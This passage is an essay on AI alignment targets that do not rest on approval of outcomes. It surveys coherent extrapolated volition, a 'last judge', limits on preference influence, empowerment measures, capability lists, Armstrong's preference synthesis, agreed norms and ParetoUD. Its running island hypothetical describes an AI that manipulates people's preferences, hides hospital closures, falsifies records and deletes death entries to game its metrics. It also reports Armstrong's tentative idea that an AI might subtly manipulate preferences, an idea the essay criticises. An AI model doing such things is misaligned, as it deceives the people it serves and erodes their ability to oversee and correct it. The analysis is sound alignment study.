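Debate improves the information that real people have. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would instead have an AI work out what people would want if they were much better informed and wiser. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is what he asks for, from his volition, which is what he would ask for if he knew better.

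The proposal extends this from one box to all of humanity. An AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Growing up together matters because people form their values in the company of others, so an extrapolation of someone thinking alone would describe a rather different person.

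The condition that we be the people we wish we were lets an AI discount some desires altogether. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. An AI that could read Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. It would conclude that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder.

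Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be doubtful:

- Spread is unpredictability. Fred may or may not want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can tell which.
- Muddle is inconsistency. Fred won't want the banana if he gets it, and will complain if he doesn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need a long education first. At a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

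The island resident who praises the clinics is a short distance from her volition if she would withdraw that praise on hearing that hers had closed. The distance is medium if she would need years of study to see why elections matter. When the distance is long, the distant self's warnings deserve attention even if its positive instructions don't. In Yudkowsky's example, our unimaginably changed future selves probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that we can't grasp. He thinks an AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but perhaps it should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

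Under CEV, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference among ten per cent of humanity could outweigh a mild, muddled one among sixty per cent. The 6,000 dissenters on the island might therefore outweigh the other 94,000 if the dissenters cared deeply and the rest approved out of habit. Yudkowsky proposed these rules but qualified them in the same essay, worrying that if every change required a compromise, people would find it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt. He meant CEV only as a starting point, from which an extrapolated humanity could choose an entirely different system.

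In the later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky keeps the idea's main conditions. He imagines people who know everything the AI knows, can consider all the arguments as fast as the AI can, and understand themselves perfectly. He recommends the target only to someone extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated aim.

CEV comes closer than the other proposals to solving the two difficulties. People who knew everything the AI knew would know about every alternative it had considered. An AI couldn't win their approval by hiding the hospital records, because they would already know what was in them. But the AI could change real people first and extrapolate from them afterwards, and a population raised to despise elections might still despise them after extrapolation.

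Trott, in *Alignment*, suggests telling an AI to do what a chosen person from before superintelligence would have wanted if they had thought about the matter carefully for a while. This removes the reward for manipulating anyone now. It also brings back some of the risk of freezing old values, although careful thought might have led the earlier person to update them. One commenter doubted that the instruction would work on a language model trained only to predict text, because the model would produce whatever usually follows such an instruction on the internet, which might well be fiction about a wise machine.

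Under CEV, the islanders lose authority over their own lives. Yudkowsky thinks that a human being should never overrule a friend in this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision should stand, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering for someone else's good. He thinks that different precautions apply to an AI. But a resident who voted for the railway, and then learned that her wiser self had voted against it, could reasonably ask what gave that self the authority to decide for her.

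### The last judge

Yudkowsky considers having a "Last Judge" check what such an AI would do before its programmers let it act. The judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person, would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. If the answer were no, the AI would not go ahead.

This is an approval test with one judge, who approves in advance, and Yudkowsky saw what was wrong with it. An American from 1800 who looked at the year 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended. But even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led there. He argues that any good future is likewise certain to contain something that horrifies us, because people's morals will have improved. He asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future.

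How much good that veto prevents depends on how often good futures shock the judge. Suppose 900 of 1,000 possible outcomes are good and 100 are bad. The judge approves 60% of the good ones, because the rest horrify him, and 20% of the bad ones. Of the 560 outcomes he approves, 540 are good, so his approval raises the probability of a good outcome from 90% to about 96%. But 360 of the 440 he rejects are also good, so most of his vetoes would block a good future.

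That could still be worthwhile if a bad future would be permanent and programmers could try again after a rejection. But repeated attempts make it more likely that the judge will approve a bad outcome. If a faulty design produces only bad outcomes, and each has an independent 20% chance of being approved, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will pass. The programmers would then be searching, in effect, for an outcome that deceives the judge, which is how siren worlds arise.

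Yudkowsky describes a case that he expects a judge would find hard. Suppose the extrapolated majority decides that infants may follow their own wishes and never grow into ordinary adults. The judge sees weeping parents and reads sophisticated arguments for the policy. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, but says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get ten correct answers. He leaves open whether the finished theory would need a last judge.

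### Defining a goal by a process

CEV belongs to a wider family of proposals for which the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the name "indirect normativity". Instead of writing down what is good, a designer writes down a procedure for finding out and tells the AI to aim at whatever the procedure would conclude. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a short version for one person. The utility of a world w is

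U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection,

and the AI should choose the action that makes the expected value of U as large as possible. This resembles the approval test, since it too rests on someone's judgment of a world, but the judge is imaginary and has had as long as he needs.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a goal completely precise. As far as he knew, it was the first exact specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. One of his worries is that very long reflection may change the person doing it. Someone who spends a very long time inside a thought experiment may stop caring much about the real world, or decide that he is living in a simulation. Christiano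 is more comfortable with asking what a person would say after a few hours at his desk, because other people can predict that more easily and the person has less time to change.

Carroll and colleagues fit these proposals into their model as privileged reward. A designer picks one state of mind, m*, as the correct one, and the AI maximises

Σ R(s(t), a(t), s(t+1); m*).

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is one example, and correcting a person's choices for known biases is another. If the designer privileges Bob's natural state, the AI leaves him alone. Diana is tired, and her trainer can nudge her to exercise. If the designer privileges the energetic version of Diana, the AI nudges her. The two cases have the same numbers, so the designer has to decide in advance which version of each person to trust.

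Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective when the designer chooses the right values to privilege. But she may choose badly, and the AI can then change someone for the worse. If she privileges Derek's ambition to be a poet, he again spends his life writing verse that he hates. The states of mind that people most admire may also be ones that no human could reach, and the model can't be used to compare those because it covers only reachable ones.

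### Why trust a wiser self?

Philosophers were arguing over full-information theories long before anyone proposed CEV. According to these theories, something is good for a person if she would want it when fully informed. Several objections to them also apply to the idealised islander.

David Velleman questioned whether there is any one way to be fully informed. A person can learn the same facts from statistics, a film or a novel, and may want different things after each. A table that lists 3,000 deaths and a recording of one woman dying outside a locked hospital can both be accurate. Showing someone both doesn't settle how long they should spend on each.

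David Sobel traces much of the problem to experience. The idealised islander would have to experience each life she compares, and the order would affect her verdict. Even ten lives could be lived in more than 3.6 million orders. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next and remembered them all at the end, she would have to recall a monk's contentment and a gambler's excitement at the same moment, and it isn't clear that one mind could take both seriously.

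Sobel also doubted that such a superior being would give good advice. Having known far better lives, she might regard her actual self much as we would regard ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. The philosopher Peter Railton's version of the theory partly answers this. He asks what the informed self would want her actual self to want in her actual position. An islander who knows everything has no use for a map of the island, but she would want her lost and ignorant self to have one. This makes the advice relevant but doesn't guarantee that the adviser is kind.

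Connie Rosati objects that a fully informed version of a person may lack the authority to speak for her. Full information would change the person so much that she might no longer share her original concerns. If an islander hears that a version of herself with a thousand lifetimes of experience wants the whole island paved with mirrors, she may reasonably regard that as a stranger's wish rather than her own.

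An islander could choose her own adviser by saying which kinds of learning and reflection she trusts. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher drawn to such theories, has explained that this doesn't settle the matter, because she may be undecided about which kinds to trust, or trust some that she would reject if she thought harder. If she leaves the choice to her idealised self, she needs to know which idealised self to ask. Brainwashing can also win the approval of those who have been through it, so their approval isn't enough to justify a procedure.

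Different people's idealised selves may also disagree. A commenter on Trott's post listed many objections to CEV, many of which involve this problem. The order in which someone hears arguments, or her mood when she hears them, could change her conclusion. There is no standard way to make a person more intelligent, so every method involves arbitrary choices. Carlsmith asks in another essay how different human hearts are from one another. If small differences grow during reflection, two neighbours who now agree about almost everything could end up wanting incompatible worlds.

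Another commenter accepted most of this but still thought that something like CEV could go well. It might not identify a single best world, but there may be many worlds that people would love, and picking any of them would be a very good result. A third suggested idealising people only moderately, for example by imagining a person twice as clever with ten times as long to think. Results might be stable at that level even if they diverged with further idealisation. He saw CEV as giving a general direction rather than one exact answer.

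A tester could look for agreement between methods instead of choosing one. Suppose the islanders are idealised in twenty ways, and all twenty versions condemn the poison that will reach the islanders' wells in year sixty, but split evenly over the railway. The AI could then act against the poison and leave the railway to the residents. Yudkowsky similarly says that an AI should keep options open where people's wishes are unpredictable, and stop or call its programmers if those wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. However, agreement is weaker evidence when the methods are similar. If one AI designed all twenty, their results might agree because the methods share its mistakes.

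Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves can't relieve people of the decision. Someone may wisely choose to defer to what she would think after ten more years, much as she defers to a doctor. But on the island, she could never ask this older self how she had reached her view. The AI would have to report it, and the pollster would again have to decide whether to believe the AI.

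## Criteria that do not rest on approval of the result

The pollster could stop asking anyone, real or imagined, whether the island has turned out well, and instead look at how the residents came to think as they do, whether they can still undo what the AI has done, or how healthy they are. Knowing that the residents are content would not answer any of these questions. But somebody has to decide what he should look at and what counts as a good result, and that decision may again depend on people's approval.

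### How people came to their views

The philosopher John Christman argues that whether a desire is really a person's own depends on its history. In an early version of his account, from 1991, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if roughly these conditions hold:

1. She didn't resist the way the desire developed when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention.
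2. Her lack of resistance wasn't due to something that hampers self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The sailor who lost interest in boats could fail this test and still be content. Suppose he learns that sailing became lonely because the railway drew his crewmates away one by one, and he says he would have fought this had he noticed. His indifference to boats is then not autonomous, even though he likes the island. Lenina, the conditioned Beta in *Brave New World*, fails for a different reason. The recorded voices that taught her to be glad also made her unlikely to question her gladness.

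The first condition still relies on the judgment of the person who has changed, although she judges the process and not the result. A woman whose school taught her to admire the AI may look back on her schooling and find nothing to resist. The second condition could exclude her answer, but a tester would have to say which kinds of schooling hamper reflection, which is hard because every child learns to reflect from somebody. It would be better to check whether the schools taught children to question the AI and whether pupils who did so got into trouble, since the tester can find out both without relying on her opinion of her education.

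Some changes in preference give us reason to trust the later view over the earlier one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that preferences change through learning and reflection, but also through drift and through adaptation to what is available. People sometimes change them on purpose, for instance by practising an art until they can appreciate it. A preference changed by learning a fact is better informed than the old one, but one changed by drift or adaptation is neither better informed nor more rational. The sailor seems to have adapted, so his history gives the pollster no reason to trust his new tastes over his old ones, or the reverse.

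Rules about influence are meant to separate acceptable causes of change from unacceptable ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The rules in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) similarly permit influence through evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument, but forbid exploiting people's biases or nudging them towards a conclusion without telling them.

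An AI that dropped the hospital closures from the news would break these rules. It is less clear how they apply to the railway, which changed the sailor without presenting him with any argument. A strict reading that allows only evidence and argument would forbid the railway and almost any other large building, while a looser reading that covers only what the AI says would miss much of how the island has changed people.

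Residents can't settle what counts as manipulation by voting on it, either. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) imagines an AI that leads users to regard covert influence and attempts to bypass their reason as legitimate persuasion. The criteria therefore can't depend entirely on what people think. The paper also leaves open whether a manipulative public health campaign could do enough good to justify itself. If the island's AI tricked smokers into quitting, it would fail a test of process even though their health improved. A fair process can also end badly. Residents might hear every honest argument and still choose a cheap way to store chemicals that poisons their grandchildren's wells.

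### Limits on how far an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran would let an AI pursue its best estimate of people's well-being, but only through policies that meet five conditions:

- **Inner coherence.** A person has short-term wants, practical goals, an identity and abstract values. The total conflict among them over time must stay below a limit.
- **Reflective endorsement.** Judged by the preferences she has at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
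- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences must not move too far or too fast from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The factual errors behind her preferences must not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

Bounded influence has the most explicit formula. Let m(t) be a person's preferences at time t and let d measure the distance between two sets of preferences. The AI's influence at time t is

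Δ(t) = d(expected m(t) under the AI's policy, expected m(t) under the baseline policy).

The condition requires the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period to stay within a budget B, and each Δ(t) to stay within a cap δ.

Suppose the sailor's love of boats would have stayed at 80 out of 100 on the baseline. The AI's policy lowers it by 2 points a year, so the gap is 2 points in year one and 60 points in year thirty, and the yearly gaps add up to 930. Another AI leaves him alone for twenty-eight years, then lowers his score by 60 points and keeps it there for the two years before the poll. Its gaps add up to only 120. A budget of 500 would therefore forbid the slow change and allow the sudden one.

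The cap would catch the sudden change, but its formula limits the total distance from the baseline at any moment. Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. With a cap of 10, the slow drift breaks the rule in year six, but an overnight shift of 9 points does not. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each year's gap with the previous year's.

Averaging is another weakness. An AI that is equally likely to make a resident much more or much less religious may leave her *expected* preferences unchanged, and so count as having no influence. Comparing the full range of possible results would fix this.

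The baseline is harder to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide where people's existing path includes discrimination, addiction or violence. They also do not say how large the budget or the cap should be, so someone has to decide how much change is too much.

Epistemic integrity works well against false stories. Suppose a resident gives a 30% chance to the false claim that her local hospital was open in year four. A tester who measures error by squaring the probability given to a falsehood would put her error at 0.09. If the AI's newspaper then persuades her that the claim is 80% likely, her error rises to 0.64, which violates the condition. But an AI that never mentioned the hospitals would leave her error at 0.09 and pass. Kanwal and Tran say that a system may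 help correct errors when there is reliable evidence, but they require only that it not make them worse. The tester also needs to learn from someone other than the AI whether the hospital was open.

The criterion of inner coherence is easier to abuse. A resident who loves quiet but believes in noisy election campaigns has conflicting preferences, and an AI could end the conflict by destroying either one. In *Brave New World*, Lenina's conditioning has removed most conflicts of this kind.

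Reflective endorsement is another form of approval after the fact, and like final reward it would count Bob's approval of his own conversion. The other conditions could prevent the AI from converting him. If an AI had barely changed someone's values and had told her nothing false, her later endorsement would be much better evidence than Bob's, mostly because of how the AI had treated her.

### Whether people can still change course

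A different test is whether the residents are still in charge. If they can bring back elections or dig out the harbour, they can undo these changes later, so nobody has to decide today whether the changes were mistakes.

Researchers have a formal measure of this kind of control, called empowerment. It is the greatest amount of information that a person's choice of action can carry about what happens next. In symbols,

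empowerment = max I(A; S′),

where A is her action, S′ is the state that follows, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can bring about. Someone who can produce eight has 3 bits of it.

Suppose the islanders, treated as one voter, can vote to keep the AI or dismiss it. How much control the vote gives them depends on how control is measured.

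| How the AI's software counts the vote | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 1 bit |
| Reverses the result at random 11% of the time | About half a bit |
| Ignores the vote and picks a result at random | 0 bits |
| Always reverses the result | 1 bit |

The last row shows a serious weakness in the measure. The vote fully determines the result, and voters who knew about the reversal could get what they wanted by voting the opposite way, but voters who don't know about it always get the opposite of what they want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises this measure for ignoring the limits of human rationality, whether people attain their goals, and how to combine the power of several people.

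*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) instead defines power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. A resident who wants the AI gone and votes to dismiss it would fail to get her way under the reversed count, so this measure can detect the problem if it models what voters would actually do. The paper also adds up power fairly across people and over time. A simple total can hide domination, because one official with 10 bits of control and nine residents with none have the same total as ten residents with 1 bit each. One way to favour equality would be to add the square roots of their scores, which gives about 3.2 for the official's island and 10 for the equal one.

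Because these measures of power cover whatever people might want, an AI can't raise its score by persuading people to want less. For example, the ability to restore elections counts even if nobody wants them. This is an advantage over approval, but it also creates a blind spot.

Suppose any islander can call a vote on restoring elections, the software counts votes accurately, and a simple majority would be enough, but nobody has called a vote in twenty-eight years. The residents may have thought about elections and decided they prefer quiet, or the schools may have made the idea unthinkable. The islanders have the same power in both cases, so measuring their power can't show which happened. The measure still has some value, because the ability to call a vote would protect a later generation that wanted elections back.

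The AI could also keep a resident from using the option without ever blocking it. Whenever she began to miss elections, it might soothe her until the wish passed. A measure of whether she could achieve a given goal would miss this, because she loses the goal before she can act on it. Kanwal and Tran argue that empowerment can't be judged by looking only at the outside world, and that an AI should avoid narrowing people's ability to revise their beliefs and values. This would apply to the soothing AI, but they don't give a way to measure that ability.

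Unused options can also disappear. If the island started with 800 nurses who could work without the AI, and half of those remaining retired each decade without replacement, only 100 would be left in year thirty. The residents could still vote to dismiss the AI, but they would immediately have trouble running a hospital.

Being able to reverse the AI's changes would not bring back the 3,000 people who died in year four. Nor is every permanent change bad. If the AI had eliminated heart disease, few people would object to being unable to bring it back. Someone therefore has to decide which options are worth keeping, unless every possible goal counts equally. In that case, the power to choose the colour of the buses might count as much as the power to choose a government. Asking the residents which options matter to them would make the criterion depend on their approval again, and after the AI's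 changes they may no longer mention elections.

### Health, freedom and other goods

Anyone with a list of things every society ought to provide would notice at once that the elections were missing. Objective-list theories of welfare hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Other theories of welfare offer less protection against an AI that changes people. If welfare is pleasure, the drug soma in Huxley's novel increases it. If welfare is getting what one wants, the sailor lost nothing once he stopped wanting to sail.

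Amartya Sen proposed judging societies by people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the first could choose to eat. Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. Someone who has never been able to vote may not feel deprived, but by this standard she is. If an AI replaced a harbour with a railway, the standard would count a sailor's lost ability to sail, as well as the new things the railway let him do.

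Suppose a tester scores the island and its earlier self out of 100 on health and political freedom.

| | Health | Political freedom | Average, equal weights | Average, health counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year zero | 50 | 70 | 60 | 57 |
| Year thirty | 90 | 20 | 55 | 67 |

Whether the island has improved depends on the weights. Nussbaum avoids this problem by setting a minimum for each capability and not allowing plenty of one to make up for too little of another. If the minimum were 50, the island would fail on freedom in year thirty whatever the weights. But someone has to choose the minimum, and the island would have failed in year zero if the minimum for health were 75.

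People also disagree about what belongs on the list. A religious islander might put worship at the top, and her neighbour might leave it out. Nussbaum replies that her entries are general enough for each society to fill in its own way, and that people don't have to use a capability, so a monk can be free to marry and stay single. This removes some of the disagreement, but a community that thinks women should obey their husbands will still object to women having some of the capabilities at all.

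Justifying the list of capabilities brings back the question of people's approval. Nussbaum gives people's informed desires a supporting role in her justification, while Sen declined to fix one list for every purpose and left much of the choice to public discussion. On the island in year thirty, that discussion would include many people who had never felt the lack of elections. If mainlanders drew up the list instead, the islanders could fairly question their authority to do so.

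An AI can also aim to score well on a list of criteria instead of achieving what the list is meant to measure. An AI that had to raise life expectancy might ban swimming to prevent drownings, and if it kept the register of deaths, it might delete some entries. A tester would need doctors and records that the AI didn't control.

People disagree least about severe harms. Religious and secular islanders can both count early death, constant pain and poisoned water against the island, and their reasons don't depend on what the AI taught them to enjoy. A short list of such harms is therefore the most useful standard to set beside approval. People couldn't use it to judge which of two healthy, peaceful islands was better. They could with a longer list, but fewer of them would accept the result.

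### Building a goal from people's present values

Stuart Armstrong, who described siren worlds, later proposed that an AI should work out a standard from each person's existing values by synthesising them into a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. He explains the plan in *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview.

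An AI can't find these values just by watching what people do. Armstrong co-wrote a proof that behaviour doesn't reveal a person's preferences without assumptions about how rational that person is. A resident who never votes may dislike voting, or may care about it but keep forgetting the date. Armstrong therefore looks for preferences in people's mental models, where they label one imagined outcome better than another. Someone might picture a trip to the cinema and prefer to go with a friend. This is a partial preference because it compares two situations and ignores the rest of the universe.

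The AI then has to combine millions of these fragments. By default, Armstrong would add up preferences about the world, weighted by their strength, so that most conflicts end in a compromise. He treats preferences about one's own identity as more fragile and combines them so that none is neglected too much. Suppose a woman wants to be both honest and independent. One plan scores 10 for honesty and 0 for independence, and another scores 6 and 4. The totals are equal, but a rule that gives the most weight to the lower score selects the second plan. Her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, can change the weights or override the defaults.

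Armstrong deliberately leaves people's values messy. Coherent extrapolated volition asks what wiser versions of people would want, but he worries that pushing people's values towards perfect consistency would throw many of them away. Complete indifference, for example, is perfectly consistent because it contains no conflicting preferences. He also bases the utility function on a person's values at a particular moment, so later changes to the sailor's tastes wouldn't alter it. But the function also preserves the person's faults at that moment, including any bigotry.

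Armstrong considers gaps in people's values the hardest problem. His example is an elected leader who starts behaving like an authoritarian. People know what they think of tyranny and of ordinary democratic politics, but this case has features of both, and they may have no settled preference about it. An AI that ends elections while running excellent clinics is at least as hard to classify. Armstrong thinks people should avoid futures so strange that their moral categories break down, because the chance of something very bad there seems higher than the chance of something very good.

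The definition did not include approval, but approval matters when the AI presents its result. Armstrong expects many people to reject an AI's account of what they really prefer simply because it comes from a machine. He suggests involving them in building the function so that they are more willing to accept it. He tentatively adds that if the function seemed safe enough, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. When a reader asked why, he answered that people's preferences are inconsistent, so they would probably insist that their true preferences differed from the function in some small way.

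The reader thought it would be better to let people change the function, and pointed out that they would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. Another objection is that the synthesis relies on many choices about weights and defaults, any of which might be wrong, so a resident who says "that isn't what I want" may have found a mistake. If the AI manipulates her until she agrees, it removes one of the few independent signs that the function is faulty. Armstrong elsewhere regards a final human check as a sensible precaution, but such a check is of little use once the AI has shaped the person who makes it.

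### Rules that people agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet the norms that fit its role, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is information about what matters but not the final standard. A good assistant, for example, admits when it is unsure what a user wants and doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It lets the user's values grow without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help the user harm others.

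On this view, developers already use approval in a more limited way than the term "human preferences" suggests. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether each one is helpful, harmless or truthful. Their ratings help the system learn these standards, but raters can be wrong about whether an answer meets them.

The island's AI has many roles, each with its own norms. A doctor shouldn't alter a scan to please a patient, and an editor shouldn't hide a story because it embarrasses the owner. The AI could break both rules while 94% of the islanders are happy. Somebody who could inspect the scans and the newspaper's archive would find the violations by checking the AI's conduct against these norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would probably object to the arrangement itself, since they favour many AI systems with different purposes over one powerful system that tries to serve everybody's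 combined preferences.

An AI that tries to follow its current instructions may also have a reason to change them. Suppose it earns a reward R(s, c) that depends on the state of the world, s, and on the context, c, which includes what people have asked for. Its total is

U = Σ R(s(t), c(t)).

If the islanders ask for honest newspapers, the AI might earn 60 points a year, because honest news upsets some readers. If they ask for cheerful newspapers, it might earn 95, which gives it a reason to persuade them to do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving an AI preferences only among outcomes that share the same sequence of requests. Such an AI would still try to produce the best honest newspaper when people asked for one, but it would have no preference between being asked for honesty and being asked for cheerfulness. They say it is still unclear how to build this into systems at scale.

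The norms still depend on a form of approval, because people have to agree on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its standards, ideally on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This protects minorities better than a poll would. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, but it may be right to give the copyright holders a veto. Similarly, the fisherman could demand a justification for filling in his harbour, and the pleasure of 94,000 other residents might not be enough.

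Agreeing on a rule means approving it in advance, which avoids some of the problems of approving a finished world. The islanders could agree in year zero that the AI must never falsify medical records, without having to imagine life in year thirty. But they couldn't foresee every case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest filling gaps with the norms that people *would* agree on, which someone then has to predict. They also want AI systems to adapt as norms change, and perhaps to help people negotiate new ones. If the island's AI did this, it could influence the rules by which people judge it. Keeping the rules of year zero forever would prevent that, but it would also preserve their mistakes. A reasonable compromise might be to let residents change most rules but require a long delay, and advice from people outside the AI's reach, before changes to the rules on elections and records.

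An AI might keep every rule and still produce a poor island. For example, it could be honest in the newspapers and careful in the clinics but overlook a cure for heart disease.

### Improvement by every standard

Carroll and colleagues propose two objectives of their own for people whose values can change. In one, constrained real-time reward, the AI maximises the total of the scores that people give at the time of each step. It may choose only among policies that leave the probability of every possible course of people's mental lives exactly as it would have been if the AI had done nothing, so it can't gain by changing people.

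This rule is stricter than Kanwal and Tran's limit, which allows some influence and compares only averages. It also forbids good influence, like that of a tutor who teaches a child to love music and so changes how the child's mind develops. On the island, a new clinic would affect what people fear and hope for, so an AI that followed the rule literally could hardly build anything. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy the rule allows is to do nothing.

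Their other objective, ParetoUD, permits influence when every version of the person agrees that it is an improvement. Let EU(π; m) be the total score that a policy π can expect if someone in state of mind m judges the whole process. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU(π; m) ≥ EU(doing nothing; m), for every state of mind m that the person could reach.

ParetoUD then picks a policy that is Pareto efficient among the unambiguously desirable ones, meaning that no other policy in that group is better by one standard and at least as good by all the rest.

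To see how this could work, suppose the sailor might end up with either his old values or his new ones, and that the two sets would score four plans as follows.

| Plan | Old values | New values | Does ParetoUD allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 40 | No, because better plans exist by both standards |
| Build clinics | 60 | 55 | Yes |
| Build clinics and a railway, filling in the harbour | 30 | 90 | No, because it is worse than nothing by his old values |
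| Build clinics and a railway, keeping the harbour | 58 | 75 | Yes |

An AI that cared only about his final approval would fill in the harbour and score 90. ParetoUD prevents this by ruling out plans he would have rejected under his old values. It doesn't choose between the two remaining plans, because the clinics alone are slightly better by his old values and the railway is much better by his new ones.

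In other cases the vetoes rule out everything except inaction. Over three steps, natural Bob gives inaction a total of 30. If the AI showed him conspiracy theories even once, his total would fall to 10 + 10 − 100 = −80. He therefore vetoes every policy that might influence him, and the AI has to leave him alone, although his influenced self would score inaction at −300. Most people would want this result for Bob. But Diana, the tired woman with an AI personal trainer, has the same scores, so ParetoUD also forbids the trainer from nudging her to exercise.

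The rule might allow a more persuasive AI to do even less, because it gives a veto to every state of mind the AI could bring about, including those it does not intend to cause. If the AI could turn the sailor into someone who hated modern medicine, that hypothetical sailor would veto the clinics.

Comparing a plan with doing nothing can also make the rule too lenient. If an AI already runs the hospitals, almost any plan that kept them open would count as an improvement by every standard, even a plan that also falsified the news. A tester would need a better baseline, and someone would have to choose it, as with the no-AI baseline.

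ParetoUD still relies on approval, but it requires approval from all the people someone might become, so any one of them has a veto. This makes approval much harder to manufacture, because creating a grateful new self doesn't remove the old self's veto.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that all of them have flaws. Some give an AI a reason to influence people in ways that seem clearly undesirable. Others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. The examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail, not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive standard exists for people whose values change, and that designers must either accept excessive caution or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another in acceptable ways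 without having solved the problem. Kanwal and Tran conclude more firmly from ParetoUD that caution becomes trivial unless someone says which changes count as improvements.

### What each criterion would find on the island

| Criterion | Detects | Misses | Where approval can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical autonomy and legitimate influence | Conditioning, hidden persuasion and suppressed questions | A fair process with a terrible result; changes that come from a railway, not a message | Asking people whether they would have resisted |
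| Kanwal and Tran's five conditions | False stories and large shifts away from the baseline | Silence about the hospital closures; harm already present in the baseline | Reflective endorsement |
| Reversibility and human power | Rigged votes and the loss of ways to dismiss the AI | People who could restore elections but have learned not to want them | Choosing which options matter |
| Welfare, capabilities or a list of goods | Early deaths and missing elections, even if nobody complains | Goods left off the list; falsified records | Choosing and weighting the list |
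| Armstrong's synthesis | Conflict with the values people held at a chosen moment | Faults in those values; later moral progress | Checking the function and getting people to accept it |
| Agreed norms | Doctored scans and broken promises | A poor result that breaks no rule | Negotiating and revising the norms |
| Constrained real-time reward | Any change in how people's minds develop | The value of good teaching; better plans that change people | Scores that people give at each step |
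| ParetoUD | Plans that are worse than inaction by any standard a person could reach | Worthwhile plans that one possible self would veto | The scores of every possible self |
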